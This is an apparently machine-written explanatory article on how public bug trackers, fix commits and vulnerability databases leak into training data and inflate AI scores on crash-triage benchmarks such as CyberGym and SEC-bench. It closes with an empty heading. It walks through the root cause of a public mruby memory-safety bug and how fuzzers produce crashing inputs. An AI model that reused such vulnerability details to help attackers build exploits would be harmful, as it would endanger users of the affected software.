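# Training-data contamination from public bug trackers in tests of AI crash triage

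## What does a crash triage test ask, and what is public about its bugs?

Crash triage means deciding which software crashes come from the same bug, finding the faulty code behind each bug, and judging how serious the bug is. Maintainers and security teams have long done this by hand, and researchers now test how well AI systems can take over parts of it. Most of these tests use bugs that developers have already fixed, because the fix provides an answer to grade against. But the crash report, the fix and often a written explanation of the bug are also on public web pages. AI companies train language models on text and code from the public web, so the answers may have been in a model's training data.

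### Memory errors, fuzzers and sanitizers

The crashes in these tests come mostly from C and C++ programs, where the programmer must keep every read and write inside memory the program has reserved. In a buffer overflow, a program might copy twenty characters into a space for eight and overwrite whatever is next to it. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after giving it back. An attacker who can choose the program's input can sometimes exploit such memory-safety bugs to run their own code. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that put these bugs at more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

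A memory error does not always stop the program. It may corrupt a value that the program uses only much later, or do no visible harm. Developers looking for such errors therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a compiler option that inserts a check at each risky memory operation. When a check fails, the program stops and prints a sanitizer report containing the type of error and the crash stack, which is the list of functions active at that moment. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report from the font library FreeType, in which the function `tt_cmap10_char_index`, called by `FT_Get_Char_Index`, read one byte beyond a buffer.

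The inputs that trigger these errors, called proofs of concept (PoCs), come largely from fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and keep those that crash it. Google has run a public fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. It continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects and, according to Wang and colleagues, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities.

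Crash triage starts with the large set of crashing inputs that a fuzzer produces. Many of these inputs trigger the same bug. Herter and colleagues, for example, tested their grouping tool on more than 300,000 crashing inputs that belonged to 50 known groups. The usual way to group inputs is to compare their crash stacks, on the assumption that similar stacks come from the same bug.

Finding the root cause, the faulty code that makes the crash possible, is harder, because the program may have gone wrong long before it failed. Meta, in announcing a repair benchmark named AutoPatchBench, warned that none of the functions on the crash stack may contain the fault. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, a large collection of past OSS-Fuzz bugs, give a sense of how common this is. Of roughly 4,600 distinct fixes, 53.7% changed a function on the crash stack. In the remaining cases, nearly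 half, the developers made their repair somewhere that the crash stack does not list. (Where developers repair a bug is only a stand-in for where the fault lies, but it is the best one available at this scale.)

Severity is the least settled part of triage. OSS-Fuzz automatically adds a security label to some crashes based on the sanitizer report and the stack, but its *Bug fixing guidance* says the true severity depends on each project's threat model, meaning who could feed the program hostile input and what they would gain. The same bug could deserve different severity ratings in a library that only reads its owner's files and in one that parses e-mail from strangers.

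### A wrong constant in mruby

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents repair vulnerabilities, analyses a bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. The bug is CVE-2022-1276 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities), and its crash and fault lie in different halves of the program.

mruby runs a script in two stages. A compiler translates the script into bytecode, and a virtual machine then executes the bytecode. Both have to follow the same convention for function calls. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered storage slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into one array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

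The bug affected statements that assign to part of a string and have many arguments in the square brackets. For these, the compiler function `gen_assignment` adds two arguments, one for any keyword arguments and one for the value on the right-hand side. When keyword arguments are present, 13 ordinary arguments therefore make 15, so packing has to start at 13. One line of the function allowed for this and set the count to 13, but the later condition that decides whether to pack still compared the count with 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments plus keywords, the compiler therefore left the arguments unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15, treated a plain value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

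The sanitizer report places this crash in `mrb_get_args`, the virtual machine's routine for reading arguments. The compiler function `gen_assignment` is absent from the crash stack because the compiler had finished before the virtual machine started. Anyone who triages from the report alone must trace why the virtual machine received 15 loose arguments back to the compiler. A type check inside `mrb_get_args` stops the reported crash, and one of the agents that Shen and colleagues tested settled for that fix. But the compiler still produces wrong bytecode, and a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds.

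The answer to this puzzle is public. *Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args* (wwkenwong, 2022), a report on the bug-bounty site huntr, includes the sanitizer's output and the crashing input, a single line of Ruby with thirteen zeros and an empty set of keyword arguments. The message on the developers' GitHub fix gives the whole root cause: "codegen.c: need to pack argument when n==13 too", because two extra arguments are coming.

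OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, has the crash site `mrb_get_args` in its title, but its metadata also list the repaired file and the function `gen_assignment`. NIST, the US standards agency that keeps the official vulnerability database, links to both the huntr report and the fix, as does Debian's *CVE-2022-1276*, a page in that Linux distribution's security tracker. OSV gives a severity score of 8.4 out of 10, which assumes an attacker with local access, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) shows 9.8, so a grader marking a model's severity judgement would have to choose between them.

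### From private report to public record

A bounty hunter reported the mruby bug. Most items in crash tests come through OSS-Fuzz, where the steps are more regular. Mei and colleagues trace these steps for issue 42508698, a bug in the image-processing program ImageMagick.

OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project as its code changes and fuzzes the new build. When an input causes a crash, the service compares the crash with known ones, reduces the input to the part that triggers the crash, and files a report that only the project's own people can read at first. For one ImageMagick bug, the maintainers had a fix in place the next day. OSS-Fuzz then reran the saved input on a newer build, which did not crash, and marked the bug as fixed. Because OSS-Fuzz runs this check about once a day rather than after every change, it can only narrow the fix to a range of commits (recorded code changes). For this bug,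 the range held 14 commits across 83 files, and the commit at which the check succeeded was a minor edit to the change log.

Under its *Bug disclosure guidelines*, OSS-Fuzz makes a bug report public 90 days after notifying the project or when the fix is released, whichever comes first. If the developers promise before the deadline to release a patch on a specific day within the following 14 days, OSS-Fuzz waits for the patch. Under an older OSS-Fuzz README, reports became public 30 days after the fix was released.

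| Step | What becomes public | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz finds the crash and files a report | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| The developers commit a fix | The changed lines and the commit message | Usually the root cause |
| OSS-Fuzz opens the issue | The sanitizer report, the crash stack, the PoC, the security label and the commit range of the fix | A provisional severity, and the material for spotting duplicates |
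| Someone obtains a CVE number | A description, the affected versions, a severity score, links to the report and the fix | Severity, and a short path to the root cause |
| Databases, Linux distributions and researchers copy the entry or write about the bug | The same facts on more pages and in other words | The same answers again |

The fix goes into an open repository as soon as the developers push it, so the answer to a triage question is often public before the question is. The last two steps are uncommon for OSS-Fuzz bugs. Mei and colleagues could link only 221 of their 6,138 bugs, under 4%, to a CVE number. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), a progress report on the service's first five months, describes a well-known exception, an arithmetic error in the encryption library OpenSSL that became CVE-2017-3732. The public trail of a typical OSS-Fuzz bug is an issue page and a commit, without the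 many copies that surround the mruby bug.

Mei and colleagues found false data in about 1,500 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records. In one, OSS-Fuzz credited the fix for a buffer overflow to a commit that only edited a README file, and the real fix came nearly two years later. More than 300 bugs labeled "fixed" still crashed the newest version of their project. A model that had memorized these records would sometimes recall a wrong answer.

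### From old bugs to test items

Much of this field builds on ARVO, a collection of reproducible bugs. Mei and colleagues began with 8,921 OSS-Fuzz issues labeled as security-relevant, reproducible and verified as fixed. For each one, they tried to rebuild the program as it stood on the day of the crash, with matching versions of the libraries it depends on (ImageMagick alone relies on 15 separate components). They included a bug if its PoC crashed the old version but not the repaired one. To find the exact fix, their software runs a binary search over the commit range, rebuilding the program and rerunning the PoC at each step, until it finds the earliest commit that no longer crashes. From a manual check of samples, they estimate that 89.4% of the fixes identified are correct. Most of the errors are changes that only kept the PoC from reaching the fault. The collection contains 6,138 bugs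 from 311 projects, each with a PoC, a fix commit and ready-made images of both versions. ARVO supplies bugs for other benchmarks rather than setting or scoring a task itself, and Meta drew the 136 bugs in AutoPatchBench from it.

CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues at Berkeley, is the largest test built from this supply of bugs, and AI companies including Anthropic report results on it in the documents they release with new models. It has 1,507 bugs from 188 projects, of which 1,368 come from ARVO and 139 are more recent. In the standard task, an agent gets the unrepaired source code and a short description of the bug, and has to write a PoC. The agent passes if the PoC crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

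CyberGym's bug descriptions come from the developers' commit messages. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to reword each message as a description of the vulnerability, keeping the meaning, the tone and any function and file names, but leaving out issue numbers and anything about how to repair the bug. They also had it discard bugs whose messages gave too little information, such as "Fix illegal memory access", and keep those whose messages gave the faulty function and the nature of the change. This filter is reasonable because an agent needs enough information to attempt the task, but it limits CyberGym to bugs that developers explained in public. The task text is also a close paraphrase of a message that may be in a model's training data. The rewording removes issue numbers but keeps function names, which are probably more likely to help a model recall the bug.

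Wang and colleagues also vary how much information the agent receives. At level 0 it has only the code. Level 1, the standard task, adds one or two sentences of public explanation. Level 2 adds the crash stack, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. An agent running on GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the bugs at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, so the short explanation more than doubled its success rate.

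SEC-bench (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws its bugs from vulnerability databases instead of the OSS-Fuzz tracker. Lee and colleagues collected 38,201 entries from OSV, looked up the bug reports behind them on GitHub and other trackers, and kept 898 that came with a sanitizer report. A team of cooperating AI agents then tried to build each program, reproduce the crash and isolate a working patch. This left 200 verified bugs, and the version Shen and colleagues used in 2026 has 300 tasks. There are two kinds of task. In the first, the agent receives a description and the sanitizer report and must produce a PoC that triggers the right error in the right place. In the second, it receives a working PoC and must write a patch, and it passes if the patched program compiles and the PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer.

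Lee and colleagues saw one way answers could leak, because developers often discuss a repair in the same bug report that describes the problem. Two members of the team read every report and deleted the patches, leaving the rest of the conversation. This keeps the answer out of what the agent reads during the test, but it cannot remove the original page from the model's training data.

None of these tests scores triage directly. Patching comes closest because a proper repair requires a correct diagnosis, though the mruby type check would also pass a test that only reruns the PoC. CyberGym's standard reproduction task reverses the order of triage by giving the agent an outline of the bug's location and cause and asking it to produce a crash. Neither benchmark scores grouping duplicates or judging severity. Their results are relevant to triage to the extent that all these tasks share one hard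 step, connecting a failure to the code responsible for it. A model that remembers the fix can skip that step.

### Contamination and memorization

A model's training corpus is the text and code its developers trained it on. The training cutoff is the date after which the developers say they added little or nothing to the corpus. Contamination means that the corpus contains a test item or material that reveals its answer. For the mruby bug, the commit message alone would reveal the answer.

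Memorization is a model's ability to recall specific training material. Contamination makes memorization possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a model may see a two-line commit message once among billions of documents and retain nothing usable. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in CyberGym between bugs from before and after the models' cutoffs. They make a related point in the benchmark's defence, that a commit shows what was wrong but not the steps that lead to a crashing input. This argument is weaker for root cause, because the commit often is the answer. Inflation is the part of a score that would disappear if the model had never seen the answers. It depends on how much the model memorized and how much recall helps with the task.

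A post-cutoff bug is one whose report and fix both became public after the model's training cutoff. Both dates matter because, under OSS-Fuzz's rule, an issue can become public weeks after the developers committed the fix. A bug that looks new from the date on its issue page may therefore have been fixed in a public repository before the cutoff.

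## How do bug reports and fixes get into training data?

Public bug reports and fixes can enter a language model's training data during pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, the developer trains it on narrower skills, often with tasks that a program can mark automatically. Companies that sell access to their models rarely list their training data, so the clearest view of pretraining comes from The Stack, a collection of source code that BigCode, an open research collaboration, published and used to train its StarCoder models.

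### Snapshots of repaired code

According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the first version of The Stack held 3.1 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages, all from GitHub repositories with licences that permit redistribution. The second version is about four times as large, at roughly 900 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). For both versions, BigCode took the latest state of each repository's main branch. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*, a method for finding contaminated test items, that model developers generally prefer recent code because models trained on old code recommend functions that libraries have since withdrawn.

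A recent snapshot of a project's source code contains the answers to tests built on its old bugs, even if nobody collected the bug reports. For example, a copy of mruby made soon after the 2022 fix includes the compiler function `gen_assignment` with the corrected condition, whether or not anything marks that line as a fix. If a crash test shows the old version of the function to a model that has memorized the new one, the model may notice the one condition that differs, or it may reproduce the corrected line without identifying the bug.

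Most fixes are small. Among the fixes in ARVO, Mei and colleagues found a median of six lines added and two removed, and 63% changed a single file. The faulty and repaired versions of a file are therefore usually almost identical.

Whether a code snapshot contains a fix depends on when developers actually repaired the code, not on the date in the tracker. OSS-Fuzz wrongly listed one buffer overflow as fixed for two years. A snapshot from that period would contain the faulty function, and a model that remembered it would recall the bug as normal code. Developers may also have rewritten a function since repairing it, but Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the fixes behind six bug-fixing benchmarks were still in place. They also found over 85% of the benchmarks' source repositories in The Stack v2.

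*TOSSS* (2026), a software security benchmark based on CVE entries, suggests that developers train models on up-to-date versions of open-source projects, so that the models see less code with known vulnerabilities. This is sensible for models that will write code, but it also fills the training data with repaired versions of the code used in tests built on old bugs.

### Commits, issues and pull requests

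The Stack v2 draws mainly on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. According to *World of Code* (2020), a paper on a similar archive, Software Heritage collects data including commits, file contents, branches and releases from GitHub, GitLab, the Debian package repository and elsewhere. The archive can therefore hold the faulty version of a function, the repaired version and the commit that fixed it. BigCode used only the latest snapshots for The Stack v2, but another developer could train on the whole history. For mruby, that would include the commit message that gives the root cause in one line.

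BigCode also added GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes with a discussion attached). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the project's own paper, includes figures for the pull requests and for their base files, the versions of the code that the changes modify. When developers fix a bug through a pull request, a corpus like this can contain the old code, the change and the explanation together.

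OSS-Fuzz keeps its issues on its own tracker, so a collection of GitHub issues misses them unless a developer copies the crash report into a GitHub discussion. Such a collection is more likely to include the bugs in SEC-bench, because some of that benchmark's bug reports came from GitHub.

### Advisories, write-ups and benchmark copies

Vulnerability databases repeat much of the material in bug reports and fixes in a tidier form. The US database published 49,230 CVE records in 2025, according to *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), a paper on training models to repair vulnerabilities.

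Few OSS-Fuzz bugs have a CVE number, but many have an entry in OSV. Mei and colleagues counted 3,381 OSS-Fuzz bugs for which OSV lists a fix. Of these, 2,219 are also in ARVO and make up more than a third of its collection. They estimate that about 83% of the fixes OSV lists are correct.

OSV also offers these records as an export. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of AI agents that filter out false alarms from code scanners, took recent OSS-Fuzz records from the export and used the fix commits to recover the faulty versions of five programs. A training corpus that included the export would contain the same links between bugs and repairs.

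Blog posts and tutorials probably matter most for famous bugs. In *OpenAnt*, a paper on a vulnerability-finding tool from the security company Knostic, Korda and Evron (2026) say models have likely trained on many publicly reproduced CVE examples. They infer this because the examples are openly available, but they did not search a corpus to check.

Benchmarks that reuse a bug can put it on the web again with a new description, and Wu and colleagues note that models are more likely to memorize text that appears repeatedly in their training data. CyberGym and AutoPatchBench reuse some of ARVO's bugs, and Mei and colleagues suggest that others use its pairs of bugs and fixes as training data. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also uses historical OSS-Fuzz bugs, taking some directly from the service because ARVO does not regularly add new ones.

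### Post-training on the same bugs

In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts a task many times while a program scores the attempts. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. Fixed bugs suit both this method and benchmarks because a computer can check the result.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, describes training an agent on bugs from OSS-Fuzz. Xiaomi chose the service because, by Xiaomi's count, it supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. For each bug, the agent receives the source code from the time of the report, the compiled test program, and a description that names the type of error and the function where the crash must occur. The agent must produce an input that causes that crash. The attempt succeeds if the new crash matches the original sanitizer report in its error type and in the topmost function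 on the stack that belongs to the project. Cybersecurity tasks made up 4% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning.

Xiaomi's cybersecurity training task is almost the same as CyberGym's and uses bugs from the same source. Xiaomi compares its scoring method with CyberGym's and criticises some of CyberGym's descriptions as too broad or wrong, but its account of the cybersecurity tasks does not mention removing bugs that CyberGym also uses. Some overlap seems likely. That would weaken Wang and colleagues' defence that a public commit does not show how to trigger the bug, because an agent that has practised on a bug until it found a working input has learned what the commit leaves out.

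Coding tasks made up 68% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, some of which came from GitHub pull requests. Where a linked issue described the intended change well enough, Xiaomi used the issue as the task. Otherwise, a language model wrote an issue-style description from the developers' patch. Xiaomi removed later commits from each project's history and cut off the network so that agents could not copy the published fix. Even with these precautions, the model still practises on public bugs that a benchmark may use later.

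### How much of this material is in the corpora?

The best-known count covers ordinary Java bugs. In *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023) used a public search tool to check 345 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real faults, against StarCoder's training data. They counted a bug as probably compromised if the data contained at least 90% of either the faulty function or the test that exposes the bug. By this measure, 39% of the functions and 35% of the tests were in the data, and 59% of the bugs were probably compromised. That share ranged from 35% in the Closure project to 92% in the Time project.

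Some matches ended at the line the developers had fixed, which suggests that the corpus contained the fixed version. The 90% threshold matters because some overlap is unavoidable. In a newer set of bugs that Lee, Kang and colleagues considered clean, the closest match for a test was still 66%, because the projects were older than the bugs. The 59% figure measures only whether the text was in the corpus, and StarCoder may have retained little of it.

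No comparable count seems to exist for OSS-Fuzz issues, ARVO or CVE entries. The nearest evidence suggests that such material may be absent from training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) studied PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in public C and C++ projects. They searched the snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that OpenAI had listed for its 2020 model GPT-3, and found no URLs from PrimeVul's repositories. They also gave seven newer models the first half of each of 100 commit messages, and no model completed any of them, even by a loose standard of similarity.

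Evertz and colleagues conclude that PrimeVul's material was probably not in the pretraining data. The Common Crawl search is only weak evidence of this for newer models, because it covers web pages from 2020 or earlier, and code corpora also come from archives such as Software Heritage. The failed completions are better evidence that these models had not memorized the messages word for word. A model could still have learned which function was at fault, which is enough to answer a root-cause question.

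Outsiders have little more to go on for closed models. Evertz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) had two outside readers check what developers disclose. The sample included twelve system cards, the documents that companies release with new models. According to the final coding, none of the cards mentioned whether the test items for its first capability score might be in the training data. A card covers dozens of tests, so a company may have addressed this elsewhere in the card. Companies usually do publish a training cutoff, and outsiders can estimate a missing one from the release date.

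### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds, according to which remedies fail to stop it. In four of them, information reaches the model during training. That information can be about the test item itself, the material behind the item, a later event that settles the answer, or the general population the item comes from. In the fifth, the model finds the answer during the test.

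| Kind | What reaches the model | Example in crash triage | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | A web crawler copies a benchmark's bug descriptions and fixes | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | The question is private, but the developers' fix commit is on GitHub | Checking the sources of each item, or writing items that combine several sources |
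| Temporal | The outcome, once it became known | A tester writes a question about an open crash, and the developers fix the bug before the next model's cutoff | Using bugs that are still unresolved at the cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | A model that has trained on many OSS-Fuzz crashes guesses the faulty function from its place on the stack | Altering or regenerating the items while testing the same skill |
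| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the fix in the project's version history | Isolating the agent and reviewing its log |

Their central claim is that keeping a test private closes only the first of these routes. If a company picks 200 fixed OSS-Fuzz bugs, writes its own triage questions and never publishes them, nobody can train on the questions. But the fix for each bug is in a public repository, and the current snapshot of the project probably contains the repaired function, so the test is contaminated from the day the company writes it.

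The company could test models on crashes that nobody has explained yet, such as those that still occur although OSS-Fuzz marked them as fixed. The answers would stay out of training data until developers fixed the bugs, after which a newer model could learn them from the fixes. Using only bugs that are unresolved at each model's cutoff would solve this, but the new bugs could still resemble old ones closely enough for a model to guess the answers. If the company altered the bugs to remove the resemblance, an agent with internet access might still find an answer during the test.

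Angulo and colleagues classify contamination as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and as derivative if it would not. The two kinds can involve nearly the same text. CyberGym's bug descriptions are reworded commit messages, so a description in the training corpus is direct contamination, while the original message is derivative. Derivative and temporal contamination can also overlap, because the fix for an old bug is both the source of the question and the event that settled it. Using a bug that became public after the training cutoff addresses both derivative and temporal contamination.

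Distributional contamination is the hardest to judge. *CyberForge* (2026) describes a way to make training data from new bugs that a language model inserts into OSS-Fuzz projects. An automatic check confirms each bug, and more capable models then work on the bugs to produce training examples. An agent trained on these examples might not have seen any of CyberGym's bugs, but it would know many of the same projects and how their test programs feed them input.

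A model might also learn where faults tend to be. By Mei and colleagues' figures, about a fifth of fixes in ARVO change the function at the top of the crash stack, so a model that always named that function would be right about that often without reading any code.

Human triagers pick up the same habits with experience, and this isn't usually considered cheating. Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without using the ability the score is supposed to show. Familiarity with OSS-Fuzz projects is part of the skill if a company claims that its model can triage crashes in those projects, but it inflates the result if the company claims that the model can diagnose unfamiliar software. To check for this, they propose changing the test items in ways that should not matter, such as renaming functions, and reporting the scores on both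 versions. In their audit of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, only 8% fully reported a control of this kind.

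## How does remembering a bug raise a triage score?

A crash report contains many names that appear almost nowhere else. For example, `mrb_get_args` occurs mainly in mruby's source code and in discussions of it, while the word "overflow" occurs in documents about thousands of bugs. Language models learn which pieces of text tend to occur together. If a model's training data included several pages about a bug, one rare name in a prompt may be enough for the model to recall what those pages had in common. The model can then give the right answer without working out why the program crashed.

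### From a crash stack to a remembered fix

CVE-2022-1276, the mruby bug with the wrong constant, shows how this could happen. The sanitizer report gives the project, the type of error and a crash stack that includes `mrb_get_args`. The OSV entry for the bug has the same function in its title, and its metadata list `gen_assignment`, the compiler function missing from the stack. A model that had memorized this entry could go straight from the crash site to the faulty function. If it had also memorized the commit message, it could explain that the compiler must pack the arguments when there are thirteen. Without these memories, it would have to trace the loose arguments back from the virtual machine to the compiler, which is what the question is supposed to test.

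Partial recall helps too. A model that remembers only that the fix was in `codegen.c` can read one file instead of the whole project. If it can also run code, it can test its suspicion, and its log will look like an ordinary investigation that happened to start in the right place.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much models recall about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from GitHub, most of them in Python. They gave models the identifier of a problem and a small part of its description, then revealed the rest piece by piece, without showing the code. Human experts checked whether each reply named the affected files or functions, described the logic of the repair, or reproduced details of the actual fix or its tests. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled details of the fix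 or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing evidence of recall, because a model that knows a popular project well can often guess which file handles a feature.

Chen and colleagues also altered the projects without changing what the code did. Rewording the problem descriptions did not change the success rates of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by two percentage points. Renaming the projects' own files, classes and functions lowered the three models' rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points. A crash stack consists almost entirely of such names, so CyberGym's reworded descriptions, which keep function names, probably leave in place the main cue for remembering a bug.

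Unfamiliar names might make any code harder to work with, so the team tested all their changes on 110 problems that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, which suggests that the earlier losses came from familiarity with the older problems. With so few solved, the check could have missed a modest loss.

Models may also fail to recall a public answer. In one test, *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities with public fixes, gave two models the exact lines to repair but did not let them run any code. One produced 5 working repairs out of 100 and the other produced none. Similarly, one agent patched only the crash site of the mruby bug, despite the bug's extensive public record.

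### What recall adds to each part of triage

How much memory can add depends on what the public record contains and on how well a model could guess without it.

When grouping duplicates, a model could draw on its memory of the OSS-Fuzz tracker and the fix commits. If it associates two different crash stacks with the same fix, it could put them in one group. It usually would not need this memory, because similar stacks usually come from the same bug. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of bug discovery, identifies a crash by the type of fault and up to three function names, which any program can compare.

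Remembering a bug could help a model when stack traces are misleading. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) points out that one bug can cause crashes with different stacks, and that separate bugs can crash in the same shared routine for copying or allocating memory. However, the tracker publishes one reduced input per issue, so it probably records few of these variants. Herter and colleagues credit part of their grouping tool's success to what its language model learned in training. That could include the bugs in their test, but general familiarity with stack traces would explain the result just as well.

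Severity is easier to guess, because there are only a few possible answers. The public record is the OSS-Fuzz security label or, for the few bugs with a CVE number, a published score. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of eight language models, used 240 reports from huntr, the site that published the mruby bug. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for about 40% of the reports, while the best combination of model and prompt was right for 49.58%. If the models had remembered many of the published ratings, they should have done better. Recall can also produce the wrong label. The mruby bug has two published scores, one high and one critical on the usual scale, so a model that remembered one would fail a test that used the other.

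The fix commit shows where the root cause is, but the crash stack often does too. Shen and colleagues found that the developers' fix was outside the functions on the stack for only 92 of the 300 SEC-bench bugs. For those 92, 64% of the patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the stack. This looks more like guessing from the crash report than remembering the fix, which was elsewhere.

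*KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a tool that diagnoses Linux kernel crashes and tests it on 279 of them. For 164 crashes, the accompanying reports, logs or other material named the faulty function, and the tool ranked that function first 53% of the time. For the other 115, it ranked the right function first only 5% of the time. Memory of the fix would raise the score most in those 115 cases, where the tool had few other clues.

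The best public sources for written explanations are the commit message, the CVE description and the developers' discussion. The original report is often less useful. Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models*, 2025) read 492 public crash reports from Java projects and found a suspected root cause in 39.84% and a suggested fix in 20.93%.

A model may be able to repeat an explanation it has seen. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), a study of questions about software projects, found that models' answers included near copies of accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Accuracy also fell when the researchers told the models to ignore what they already knew, but that instruction may also have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge.

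A full explanation is hard to guess, but a plausible one can still earn marks. In the Linux study, GPT-5.2 graded the explanations on a five-point scale. The average score for clarity was almost the same whether the tool had picked the right function (4.28) or the wrong one (4.18), but the average for agreement with the real fix was 3.65 with the right function and 2.48 with the wrong one. If a test marks only clarity, a model gains little from remembering the answer.

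### A simple model of the score

A short formula shows how recall changes a score:

S = (1 − m)a + mr

Here S is the test score, a is the success rate on bugs the model has never seen, m is the share of test bugs it remembers, and r is its success rate on those. Suppose a model solves 40% of unseen bugs, remembers a quarter of the test bugs and solves 95% of those. Its score is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.54. A stronger model that solves 90% of unseen bugs, with the same m and r, scores about 0.91.

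Subtracting a from both sides gives the inflation:

S − a = m(r − a)

Memory helps only where the model would otherwise have failed, so inflation shrinks as the model gets better at analysis. The table keeps m at 0.25 and r at 0.95. The numbers are illustrative, though the first row is close to the Linux tool's success rate on crashes without hints.

| Success on unseen bugs (a) | Score (S) | Inflation (S − a) |
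|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

A model's score can therefore be badly inflated on hard questions but almost accurate on easy ones. This may also partly explain why researchers measured less inflation in 2025 than in 2023. Even a small inflation can matter near the top of the scale, where one or two points may decide which model ranks first.

The formula assumes that memory raises success on remembered bugs and does not affect success on the rest. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) supports this with an experiment in a distant field, product recommendation. The researchers deliberately added test items to a model's training data. On a set of film ratings, the model's ranking accuracy rose by 29.3% for the items it had been trained on and by 2.6% for the others.

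The assumption that remembered bugs are as hard as the rest is less secure, because famous bugs may have clearer reports and simpler causes. If the model in the first example could have solved 60% of the remembered bugs by analysis, its score would still be 0.54, but the inflation would be about 0.09 instead of 0.14. False memories can also lower r, and if r falls below a, recall lowers the score.

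### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Two models with the same skill can get different scores because one has a later training cutoff. Suppose that both solve 40% of unseen bugs and 95% of the bugs they remember, but the newer one remembers 25% of the test and the older one 5%. The newer model then scores 54% and the older one 43%. Even if the older model solved 45% of unseen bugs, it would still score lower, at about 48%. If both models solved 90% of unseen bugs, the same difference in memory would put the newer model only one point ahead.

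OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because it concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Models that had seen the problems were more likely to solve them, because some tests require details that the problem statement leaves out.

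A model with a later training cutoff doesn't always remember more bugs. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and Mamede, 2024) found strong signs that an older model, codegen-multi, had memorized the Java bugs in Defects4J, but only limited signs in Llama 3.1, a newer model with more training data. The developer's choice of training tasks also matters, since a model that has practised on OSS-Fuzz crashes, as Xiaomi's has, may remember more of them than a newer model that has not.

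Comparing two tools that run on the same model avoids some of these problems. *MemRepair* (2026), a paper on an agent that repairs vulnerabilities, uses DeepSeek-v3.2 in every system it compares, so that any difference should come from the tools. This comparison works only if the model recalls the same bugs with each tool. A tool that shows the model more of the project's files also supplies more names that could trigger recall, so the share of remembered bugs may depend on the tool as well as the model.

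### Recall and expertise

Human experts also use prior knowledge to diagnose crashes. An experienced mruby developer knows the convention for packing arguments and would suspect the compiler if an expected array were missing. A model that learned this convention from mruby's source code has expertise. If it remembers only that the developers fixed one bug by changing a 14 to a 13, it has the answer to that bug and little else. The difference is whether the knowledge would help with a crash that nobody has diagnosed yet.

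MemRepair makes a similar distinction for its agent, which looks up past repairs while it works. It allows repairs of other vulnerabilities, but removes any with the same CVE number as the bug in question and any code from after the bug's disclosure.

Familiarity with a project can also save effort without supplying the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a bug in the web framework Django that an agent fixed in 37 actions with the original names and in 217 with the new ones, submitting the same patch both times. With the original names, the agent went almost straight to the right files, as an experienced Django developer might. This looks more like expertise than recall of the fix, although the log alone isn't enough to rule out recall.

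### Is recall a useful skill?

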